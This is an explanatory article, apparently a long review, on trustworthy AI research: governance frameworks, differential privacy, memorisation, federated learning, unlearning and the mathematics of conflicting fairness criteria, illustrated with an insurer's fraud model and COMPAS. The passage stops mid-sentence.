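# Trustworthy AI research: can protection against privacy, bias and rights violations be built into algorithms?

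## What trustworthy AI research aims to do

Trustworthy AI is a research programme, mostly in computer science, that aims to give AI systems properties that merit trust, such as privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability. These systems include chatbots and software that scores loan applications or reads medical scans. Researchers in the field often prefer to build protections into the algorithm, because rules about who may use a system, and for what, need someone to enforce them, while a built-in safeguard covers everyone whose data or case the algorithm processes, including people who never learn that the system exists.

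Trustworthy AI research grew out of dissatisfaction with accuracy as a measure of quality. In *Trustworthy AI*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) describe how developers had long judged their work mainly by how often its predictions were right. This measure made training tractable and products easy to compare, but a system could score well and still be fooled by attacks too small for a person to notice, treat under-represented groups worse, or leak its users' data. Separate groups of researchers worked on privacy, on bias in hiring and lending, and on inputs altered by attackers. Li and colleagues found the results fragmented and set out to bring them together.

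By then, official bodies had given this work a common name, "trustworthy AI". On 8 April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Union presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. Six weeks later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed with its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). None of these documents is legally binding, but the EU has since passed a binding AI Act.

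### The properties on the lists

The EU group named seven requirements. A system should be robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, treat people fairly, and be open about how it works. Humans should oversee it, someone should be accountable for its results, and it should benefit society and the environment. The OECD's five principles cover much the same ground, with fairness and privacy placed under respect for human rights and democratic values. NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. The first, validity and reliability, is the base for the rest. The others are safety; security and resilience; privacy; explainability and interpretability; accountability and transparency; and fairness, which NIST words as "fair with harmful bias managed".

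Researchers can readily express some of these aims as numbers. For privacy, they can limit how much any one person's data can change the output. For fairness, they can compare error rates between groups of people. For robustness, they can count how often a small change to the input changes the answer, or prove that no change below a certain size can do so. Explainability can only partly be measured this way. A method can list the facts that weighed most in the rejection of a loan application, but whether the list helps depends partly on the applicant.

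Accountability cannot be translated into a property of an algorithm. The OECD places it on "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate a system, and expects them to keep records and answer inquiries. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a study of software auditing, likewise treats accountability as a duty to justify how a system was designed and run, which lasts throughout the system's life. Nobody can tell from a model's parameters whether people have met that duty, or whether they provide human oversight and the accessible redress that the EU group asked for.

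NIST calls every property on its list socio-technical, meaning that it depends on people and organisations as well as code. It leaves people to judge which metric should represent a property and what value is good enough. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) reports that deep-learning research tends to treat trustworthiness as inherent in the system. The two positions can be reconciled, because people choose the metric and the threshold, but whether a model meets that threshold then depends on the model. Politics can influence those choices. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which the agency is now revising.

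Trustworthiness also differs from trust. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever that person relies on. People can trust a system that leaks their data and distrust one that does not, so an opinion poll about trust cannot show whether a safeguard works. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) sets out some philosophers' argument that trust in an artefact is a category mistake, because genuine trust carries the possibility of betrayal and only a person can betray. On this view, people merely rely on machines. The objection matters little here, because one can still ask whether relying on a given system for a given purpose is justified, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of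 Large Models* (2026) defines trustworthiness in those terms.

### How a model makes mistakes

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually produce it by fitting it to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, an insurer that wants to catch fraud can train a model on old claims that investigators have already sorted into fraudulent and honest. The model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1. The insurer then chooses a prediction threshold, say 0.7, and sends every claim that scores higher to an investigator. A chatbot is also a model fitted to training data, but its output is text.

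A yes/no prediction of this kind has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 claims of which 100 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

The model is right about 870 claims, an accuracy of 87%. A model that flagged nobody would reach 90%, so accuracy alone is not very informative. The false positive rate matters more to an honest customer. Of the 900 people who should not be flagged, the model flags 90, or 10%. The false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged as a proportion of everyone, is 9%. An investigator would care more that only 60 of the 150 flags, or 40%, are correct. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people.

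To check for fairness, researchers split the table by protected group, meaning a group defined by a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law restricts different treatment. Suppose 300 of the 900 honest claimants belong to an ethnic minority, and 60 of the 90 false positives fall on them. Their false positive rate is then 20%, against 5% for the other 600. The overall rate of 10% does not show this difference. Deciding which figures should match across groups is harder, and mathematicians have proved some awkward results on the question.

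All these numbers were measured on particular data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data, or the training data, and the data the model receives in use. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system was trained on sunny scenes and must then cope with rain and darkness. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes a program that recognises a wearer's activity from two motion sensors and can lose much of its accuracy when one of them switches off to save power. For the insurer, the shift might come after a flood, when thousands of honest people file the kind of large, hurried claim that used to suggest fraud.

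### Where a protection can go

Developers can build a protection into a model at three points: the data, the training objective and the output rule.

Developers can start by changing the training data. One common method is reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others. If the insurer's old files contain few honest claims from the minority, the developer can make each of those claims count double. Mamun and colleagues list reweighting and resampling among the standard remedies when a medical dataset has too few cases of a rare condition. Developers can also remove material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper et al., 2026) recommends shared filters that keep child sexual abuse images and weapons protocols out of training data.

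The training objective is the quantity that training tries to make small. Ordinarily this is some measure of error. A developer who also cares about the gap between two groups can add it to the sum:

objective = error + λ × (difference in false positive rates between the groups)

The developer sets λ (lambda). When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. As λ grows, training sacrifices more accuracy where necessary to close the gap. In practice, developers replace the difference in rates with a smoother quantity, because training works by small improvements and a count of wrongly flagged people changes in jumps.

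The output rule determines how a score is used after the model produces it. The insurer could leave its model unchanged and flag minority claimants only if they score above 0.8, while keeping the threshold at 0.7 for everyone else. This takes little effort and works on a model bought from another company. But the insurer has to know each claimant's group when it decides, and it can treat two people with the same score differently, which discrimination law may forbid.

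In this sense, neither a human reviewer nor a contract limiting what the insurer may do with the scores is built in. Content filters around a chatbot are a borderline case. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface or a filter. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run the model without the filter. The contributors judge that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

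### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an algorithm "inherently robust" against privacy breaches or discrimination is making three claims. The first is that developers can build a specific property into the model, such as a gap in false positive rates between groups of less than two percentage points on a stated set of test data. The second is that the model keeps this property once it is in use. The third is that the property prevents harm to rights, meaning damage to an interest that the law protects, such as privacy, equal treatment or the chance to contest a decision.

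A test score does not by itself show that a system will be reliable in later use. NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability, under which an item performs as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions", and a test score does not cover the period or conditions of later use. The Singapore Consensus reports consistent gaps between AI agents' results on benchmarks, which are standardised tests, and the tasks those agents can reliably do outside them. Those gaps concern capability, but it would be rash to assume that test results for fairness or privacy predict behaviour in use any better.

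The third claim is harder to establish. Suppose the insurer does equalise its false positive rates, and the equality holds for years. An honest customer whom the model flags may still wait eleven months for her money with nobody to appeal to. Equal rates distribute this bad treatment evenly across groups but do not remove it. NIST acknowledges that a system can make fairly balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise holds that numerical parity alone does not establish fairness. The Singapore Consensus adopts two old engineering terms for the difference. Verification is the question "did I build the system right?" and validation is the question "did I build the right system?" Most of the mathematics in this field belongs to verification. The harm can also sometimes be prevented without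 the property. An insurer that paid first and investigated afterwards would spare its honest customers most of the damage, even with the unimproved model.

### Malfunction and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The legal blog Inside Privacy summarizes malicious use as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters. Both can violate the same right. A chatbot that recites a stranger's address from its training data has malfunctioned, while a stalker who asks a chatbot to piece the address together from public photographs is using it maliciously, though the chatbot may work perfectly.

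Some attacks combine deliberate misuse with a fault in the system. Li and colleagues mention patterned glasses that let the wearer evade a face-verification system by exploiting such a fault. A more robust model would prevent this, but robustness does not prevent misuse that exploits no fault. For example, a face-recognition system that disguises cannot fool works better for a bank checking its customers, and also for a police force tracking peaceful protesters.

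Built-in protections offer some defence against misuse. A model that never saw abusive images in training should be worse at producing them, and developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, though these refusals are not reliable. The Singapore Consensus cites a crowd-sourced exercise in 2025 that produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 models in production. It also reports steep growth in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and in "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. It concludes that prevention alone is insufficient and devotes a chapter to society's capacity to absorb and respond to such incidents. The OECD had already revised its principles in 2024 to cover intentional and unintentional misuse, calling on AI actors to put safeguards in place. Harm can also occur without fault or malice, as when an agency uses an accurate model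 as its designers intended, but to carry out a policy that infringes people's rights.

Different kinds of evidence test different claims. A mathematical proof can establish that a model has a property in every case its assumptions cover, but not that the assumptions hold in a particular office or that anyone is better off. Laboratory tests measure the property on data that researchers have chosen. If some of that data comes from another year or city, the tests also give some indication of whether the property will last. Field trials use a system on real cases, so they can test whether the property lasts and, where researchers follow what happens to the people concerned, whether it prevents harm. Records of deployed systems cover longer periods and far more people, though the operator usually decided what to record. Case reports can show that a protection failed to prevent a harm, or that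 the harm occurred in a way the protection did not cover, but not how often this happens. Surveys of research, audits and legal rules do not test any protection directly, but they show which properties people measure and whether anyone other than the developer checks.

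## What proofs guarantee about privacy

Deleting names from a dataset does not make it anonymous, because the remaining details can identify people. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney took medical records that Massachusetts had released without names and matched them with public voter rolls by sex, zip code and date of birth. The people she identified included the state's governor, William Weld. She found that those three facts single out 87% of the US population. The NIST draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) adds that such matching keeps getting easier because there is more and more data to match against.

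Publishing only totals can also fail to protect privacy. If a company reports how many of its staff have diabetes, and then how many staff other than Anna have it, the difference reveals whether Anna does. Adding a little random error, or noise, to each total does not help if an analyst can ask enough questions. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) cites a proof by Dinur and Nissim that someone with ordinary computing power can rebuild almost the whole database from the answers unless the noise is at least on the order of the square root of the number of rows.

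### The definition

Dwork and colleagues responded with a definition that researchers now call differential privacy. It limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. Imagine running the computation on two datasets that are identical except for Anna's record. An exact count could give the difference away, so the computation has to involve chance, and the definition compares probabilities:

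P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the randomised computation, x and x′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible outputs. The inequality must hold in both directions. With ε (epsilon) at 0.1 and δ (delta) at zero, one person's record can't make any outcome more than about 10.5% more likely, including the success of an attack that nobody has invented yet. The 2006 paper used only ε. Researchers added δ, a small extra allowance, soon afterwards.

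A count is the simplest example. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV, and the true number is 412. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The clinic draws a random number y from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, in which the probability of y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|), and publishes 412 + y. If it publishes 415 and Anna is one of the 412, the noise was 3, which has probability proportional to e^(−3ε). Without her, the count would be 411 and the noise 4, which has probability proportional to e^(−4ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second, which is the most the definition allows, and no other published number gives a larger ratio.

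About 95% of the time, the noise stays within 3 of zero at ε = 1 and within 30 at ε = 0.1. Its size does not depend on how many patients the clinic has. An error of 30 matters little in a national total, but it makes the figure for a single ward useless. For other statistics, the noise has to grow with sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the result. One billionaire can greatly change a sum of incomes, so analysts first cap each income.

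### What ε means for an observer

Suppose an observer already knows everyone else's data and wants to know only whether Anna is in the dataset. Before seeing the output, the observer believes with probability p that she is. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, prove that when δ is zero, the definition is equivalent to a limit on how far this belief can move. It can rise to at most

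p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

and a matching formula limits how far it can fall. Putting numbers into the formula gives these ceilings:

| ε | Observer starts at 50% | Observer starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee still allows an attacker to become nearly certain that someone is in the data, even if that seemed a remote possibility beforehand. Real attackers may not get that far, because they rarely know every other record. But the proof itself provides almost no reassurance, so any confidence must come from tests. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, and note that many deployments use values between 1 and 20.

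There is no settled method for choosing ε. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) proposes that the data holder first decide how much an attacker's odds may rise from each starting point. For example, the data holder might tolerate a tenfold rise from odds of 0.1 but only a doubling from even odds. In the setting above, the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so allowing only a doubling means setting ε to about 0.69 or less.

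The other parameter, δ, is easy to misread. A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's entire record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ must be far smaller than 1/n. Kazan and colleagues show that many writers are wrong to describe δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails. Their example is a manager who thinks it 50% likely that a certain employee complained about him in a staff survey. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the published results leave his belief between about 48% and 52%. With δ at one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues can prove only that these limits hold with at least 99% probability, whereas the common description of δ implies that they fail just once in ten million times.

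The meaning of ε also depends on how "differing in one record" is defined. Kazan and colleagues add or remove a person, while Dwork and colleagues replace one record with another, which keeps the total fixed. Many practical systems use the replacement version, but there were no limits on an observer's belief for that version when δ is above zero until *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) supplied some.

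### Repeated use and later processing

Each new answer computed from the same data weakens the guarantee. If the clinic published its HIV count a thousand times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and recover the true figure. Under the basic composition theorem, the combined answers still satisfy a guarantee whose ε and δ are the sums of the individual values, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 together satisfy ε = 1. Practitioners therefore speak of a privacy budget. To stay within it, a system that answers analysts' questions on demand must eventually refuse new ones, which can be a serious problem for the people who depend on it.

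Simple addition is pessimistic, because the noise in different answers partly cancels out. A later result, advanced composition, gives a total that grows more slowly if a small δ is allowed. For a hundred analyses at ε = 0.1, addition gives a total of 10, while advanced composition with δ = 0.00001 gives about 5.9.

Processing a differentially private output does not weaken the guarantee, provided that nobody goes back to the original data. The clinic can round its noisy count or replace a negative one with zero, although replacing negative counts makes the published figures too high on average. The guarantee also holds if an attacker combines the count with any other database. The same rule covers a model trained with differential privacy. Its answers are computed from its parameters, so a million users can question it for years without further privacy loss for the people in the training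 data. Most properties measured in a laboratory may disappear under distribution shift, but this guarantee remains because it depends on how the developers trained the model, not on the data it meets later. Retraining on the same people's data, however, uses more of the privacy budget.

### Training a model privately

A model's parameters can depend on its training data in ways too complicated to analyse, so adding enough noise to the finished model to cover the worst case would ruin it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, add noise during training instead. Training proceeds in many small steps, each of which uses a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Their method modifies each step as follows:

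1. Pick a random group of examples, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number, and divide by the expected group size.
5. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

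Clipping ensures that no single example can change the sum by more than C, just as one person could change the clinic's count by at most 1. The noise then hides a contribution of that size. Clipping shrinks long gradients the most, and these tend to come from examples that the model still gets wrong.

The paper's main advance was a better way to calculate the running total. In one example, training takes 10,000 steps and each step uses about 1% of the data, so each person's record is used about a hundred times. With σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier composition theorem gave an ε of about 9.34. The new method, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss, gave 1.26. Leaving δ aside, this lowers the limit on how sure an observer can become that a person's record was used, from 99.99% to 78% for an observer who starts at 50%. The noise and the model are the same in both calculations,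 so the improvement comes only from the proof. A large published ε may therefore reflect a loose proof as well as weak protection.

The proof also assumes that the developer picks each group independently at random. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that, for efficiency, developers usually shuffle the data and cut it into groups, which differs slightly from the procedure the proof covers. Software can introduce other gaps. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise added to a very large number can vanish. An analyst who can time a query may learn from the delay whether a particular person is in the data. Near and Darais advise organisations to use well-tested software libraries rather than write their own.

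### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from other people's data. Suppose a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a smoker named Joe. This does not breach the guarantee, because the same thing would have happened if Joe had stayed out of the study. The choice is defensible, since a rule against all such inferences would rule out most useful research. Still, the proof does not cover the harm to a woman when a shop's model correctly infers from her purchases that she is pregnant, using a pattern it learned from other customers.

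Protection also weakens when a person's information appears in more than one record. If each record is protected at ε and the person's information appears in k of them, the guarantee for that person is only kε. A phone number that appears in 20 emails, each protected at ε = 0.5, has a total ε of 10, which puts the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success close to certainty.

Organisations can protect each record separately or protect everything one person contributes, however many records that is. Near and Darais call this choice the unit of privacy and consider it in many ways more important than ε. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the stand protects single purchases, its published total hides whether he bought 610 lattes or 611, but an observer could still work out that he bought hundreds. Similarly, protecting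 single taxi trips can leave a passenger's home address exposed if she travels there every night. Protecting everything a person contributes is safer but requires more noise.

In text, it can be impossible to find a good unit of data to protect. An email that Anna writes about Joe's illness affects Joe's privacy, but a system that protects data by author treats it as Anna's. Protecting each document separately can also leave Joe exposed, because his illness may come up in many documents by different people. What a chatbot's "user-level" privacy protects therefore depends on who counts as the user.

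Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what an organisation releases through the private computation. It does not protect exact figures that the organisation publishes separately, or the original records if someone steals them. People can add noise to their own data before handing it over, so that a theft exposes only noisy data, but the combined noise is then much larger and the results less accurate. Near and Darais conclude that the strongest protection is not to collect the data, and warn organisations against treating differential privacy as an excuse to collect more. According to NIST, the final version of the guidelines, published in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), has more precise wording. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said that there is still "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

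### Rare cases and the cost of privacy

Private training usually lowers accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites image-recognition accuracies of 98% and 82.7% on two standard tests with private training, against 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Better methods should close some of this gap, but Feldman proved that part of it is unavoidable for certain kinds of data.

His argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare. A collection of bird photographs may contain thousands of robins and a single picture of an unusual species half hidden by leaves. Learning that picture's label will help with future pictures if its kind makes up about one in n of all pictures, where n is the size of the training set, but it is useless if the kind is so rare that the model will never be given another. Nobody can tell from one example which is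 true, so a developer who wants the benefit of the useful labels must let the model retain the useless ones too.

Feldman measures memorisation of an example's label as the difference between two probabilities: that the model labels the example correctly when it was in the training data, and that it does so when it was not. His theorem then puts a minimum on the error:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

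Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds of example, 50,000 training examples and ten labels. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are one-offs, meaning that no other training example is of the same kind. The lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that does not fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

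Differential privacy limits memorisation by design. If all ten labels are equally likely, a private model can label a one-off training example correctly with a probability of at most e^ε/10 + δ. At ε = 1 that is 27%, which in Feldman's example implies at least 6 percentage points of extra error. At ε = 2.3 the limit reaches 100%, and the theorem no longer implies any loss of accuracy on one-offs. The unavoidable error therefore arises at the small values of ε that provide real protection. More data reduces this error. In a version with 5,000 kinds and ε of about 1.8, the minimum extra error falls from 3.5 points with 10,000 examples to 1.5 points with 50,000. The extra error also tends to be higher for smaller groups of people, since a dataset contains fewer examples of them.

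Memorising a medical record is much more alarming than memorising a label. Later work extended the argument to the content of the examples, including details irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies simple problems in which a model must recognise members of a cluster after seeing n of them. In one problem, the information that any accurate model must retain shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In another, each additional example cuts it to about a quarter of its previous level. Models therefore need to memorise mainly when a cluster has very few examples.

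It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary datasets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls that question open, and *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites a result as a reason not to interpret the need for memorisation too broadly. Research on private training gives the theory some support. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) analyses how clipping and noise suppress memorisation of class-specific features, and finds, both mathematically and in experiments, that accuracy falls most on rare cases.

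### Federated learning and unlearning

In federated learning, the training data stays on people's phones or in separate hospitals. A central server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update from its own data, and the server averages the updates into a new model. The server therefore has no central store of raw records that could leak.

Federated learning does not by itself limit what participants' updates reveal. For example, a model might predict a number by multiplying each fact about a person by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. If a phone computes its gradient from one person's record, the entry for each weight equals that fact multiplied by the entry for the constant. Unless the prediction was already perfect, the server can recover the record exactly by dividing one by the other. Larger models and groups of records make this harder, but without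 added noise there is still no ε to bound the privacy loss. Participants can use cryptography to show the server only the sum of their updates, yet the finished model may still have memorised their data. To obtain a guarantee, developers have to clip each participant's update and add noise, as in private training. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) credits McMahan and colleagues with showing that this can protect all of a user's data with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

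Machine unlearning addresses a different problem, that of a person who wants her data removed after training. Deleting her record from the database leaves its influence on the model in place. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch without her record:

P[U(A(D), D, z) ∈ S] = P[A(D without z) ∈ S]

Here A is the training procedure, D the dataset, z the record to remove, U the unlearning procedure and S any set of possible models. The definition compares probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

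Retraining from scratch meets the definition but takes a lot of computation for a large model. Developers can reduce this by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions, so that they retrain only one model after a deletion. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close, often in the sense of ε and δ. A model trained with differential privacy at a small ε is close to the one that would have existed without the record, even before a deletion request.

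Even exact unlearning applies only to the new model and the record named in the request. If Anna's address also appears in a neighbour's emails, the new model can still learn it from them. Anyone who kept a copy of the old model still has whatever it memorised. They may also be able to compare the two models and work out what she asked to have removed.

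## What proofs establish about fairness

Researchers who want a mathematical guarantee of privacy mostly use one definition, differential privacy. Fairness has no such standard definition. The philosopher Brian Hedden, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, discusses eleven statistical criteria for fairness, and the best-known ones conflict with each other.

The conflict came to public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the scores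 of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were correct. In her data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, equally reliable ratings lead to unequal error rates.

### Criteria for groups

For the insurer's fraud model, the main criteria for comparing protected groups are these:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Moral idea |
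|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(flag) | Groups should share a burden or benefit in proportion to their size |
| Equal false positive rates | P(flag, given honest) | Innocent people should run the same risk whatever their group |
| Equal false negative rates | P(no flag, given fraud) | Guilty people should be equally likely to escape |
| Predictive parity | P(fraud, given flag) | A flag should be equally good evidence against anyone |
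| Calibration | P(fraud, given score s), for every s | A score should mean the same for everyone |

Equal selection rates suit decisions such as hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a bank could meet this criterion by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, and that the criterion rules out a perfect predictor whenever outcome rates differ between groups. They propose equalising false positive and false negative rates across groups instead, which they call equalised odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people who merit the good outcome, so those who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group.

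A model can have calibration without predictive parity, and vice versa. Suppose a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of fraud in both groups, and likewise for every other score. If most flagged people in one group score 0.75 and most in the other score 0.95, about 75% of those flagged in the first group will have committed fraud, compared with about 95% in the second. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration matters because, without it, an official who knows a person's group has a reason to interpret the same score differently.

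The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle which fairness criterion is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. People can be alike in what they go on to do, which supports equal error rates, or alike in their risk scores, which supports predictive parity.

### Criteria for individuals

All of these criteria compare averages, so they promise nothing to any one person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a criterion called individual fairness:

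D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, M(x) is the set of x's probabilities of receiving each outcome, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. If two claimants are 0.05 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most five percentage points.

The definition generalises differential privacy, which requires similar outputs for similar datasets. Similarity between datasets is easy to define because one can count the records that differ, but much of the disagreement over fair hiring is about how similar two job applicants are. The paper acknowledges that obtaining d is among the hardest parts of the scheme, and suggests that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it.

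Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a different idea, that nobody should fare worse because of their group. They require that

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y, given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y, given X = x and A = a)

A is the person's group, X is all the other data the model has about them, and Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction they would have received had they belonged to group a′. In this hypothetical case, anything that group membership causes, such as lower income due to discrimination, also changes, and everything else stays the same. Calculating this prediction requires a causal model of which facts influence which others. The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to base predictions only on facts that group membership does not influence.

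The causal model is also the weak point of counterfactual fairness. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that analysts must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare. Some scholars doubt that one can change a person's sex and hold the rest constant. If part of being male in a given society is being steered towards mathematics, a man's mathematics degree is not separate from his sex. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness largely amounts to requiring equal selection rates.

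### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Four numbers describe how a yes/no rule performs in one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group's claims that are fraudulent.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that the model flags.
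- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. Predictive parity means equal PPV.

In a group of N people, the model makes TPR × p × N correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of honest people, (1 − p) × N, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people and a model with a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both:

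| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

The flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of fraud in each, but an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in the other group.

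The insurer can remove this difference in two ways, each with a drawback. If it keeps predictive parity and cuts group A's false positive rate to 3.75%, the equation implies that it will catch only 15% of that group's fraud instead of 60%. It could instead give up predictive parity and raise group B's false positive rate to 15%, while still catching 60% of the fraud there. Both error rates would then match, but 90 more honest people in group B would be flagged without any more fraud being caught, and only half of that group's flags would be correct. Chouldechova thinks that giving up predictive parity may still be the best choice in some cases, because the alternatives equalise one error rate by making the other more unequal.

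Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration, with 70% of people who score 0.7 being positive in each group, and also for equal average scores among each group's positives and among each group's negatives. Call those two averages u and v. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, or p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × v

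The same u and v must satisfy this equation for both groups. If the base rates differ, that is possible only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means the score is always right. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the yes/no version, they can hold with different base rates if no flag is ever wrong, even if the model misses some fraud, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

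Requiring equal selection rates does not avoid the conflict either. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model flags honest people as often as fraudsters. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that human decision-makers face the same trade-offs.

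### Replies to the incompatibility result

One reply is to accept small violations. Chouldechova shows that letting PPV differ slightly between groups permits a wide range of error rates. In the example, if flags were right 85% of the time in group A and 75% in group B, the false positive rates would be 10.6% and 5%, about half the previous gap. This combination satisfies the equation, but the insurer may not have a model that achieves it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the permitted violations shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must become nearly equal or the model's predictions must become nearly perfect.

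Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness must remain. For any yes/no outcome and any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, they prove that

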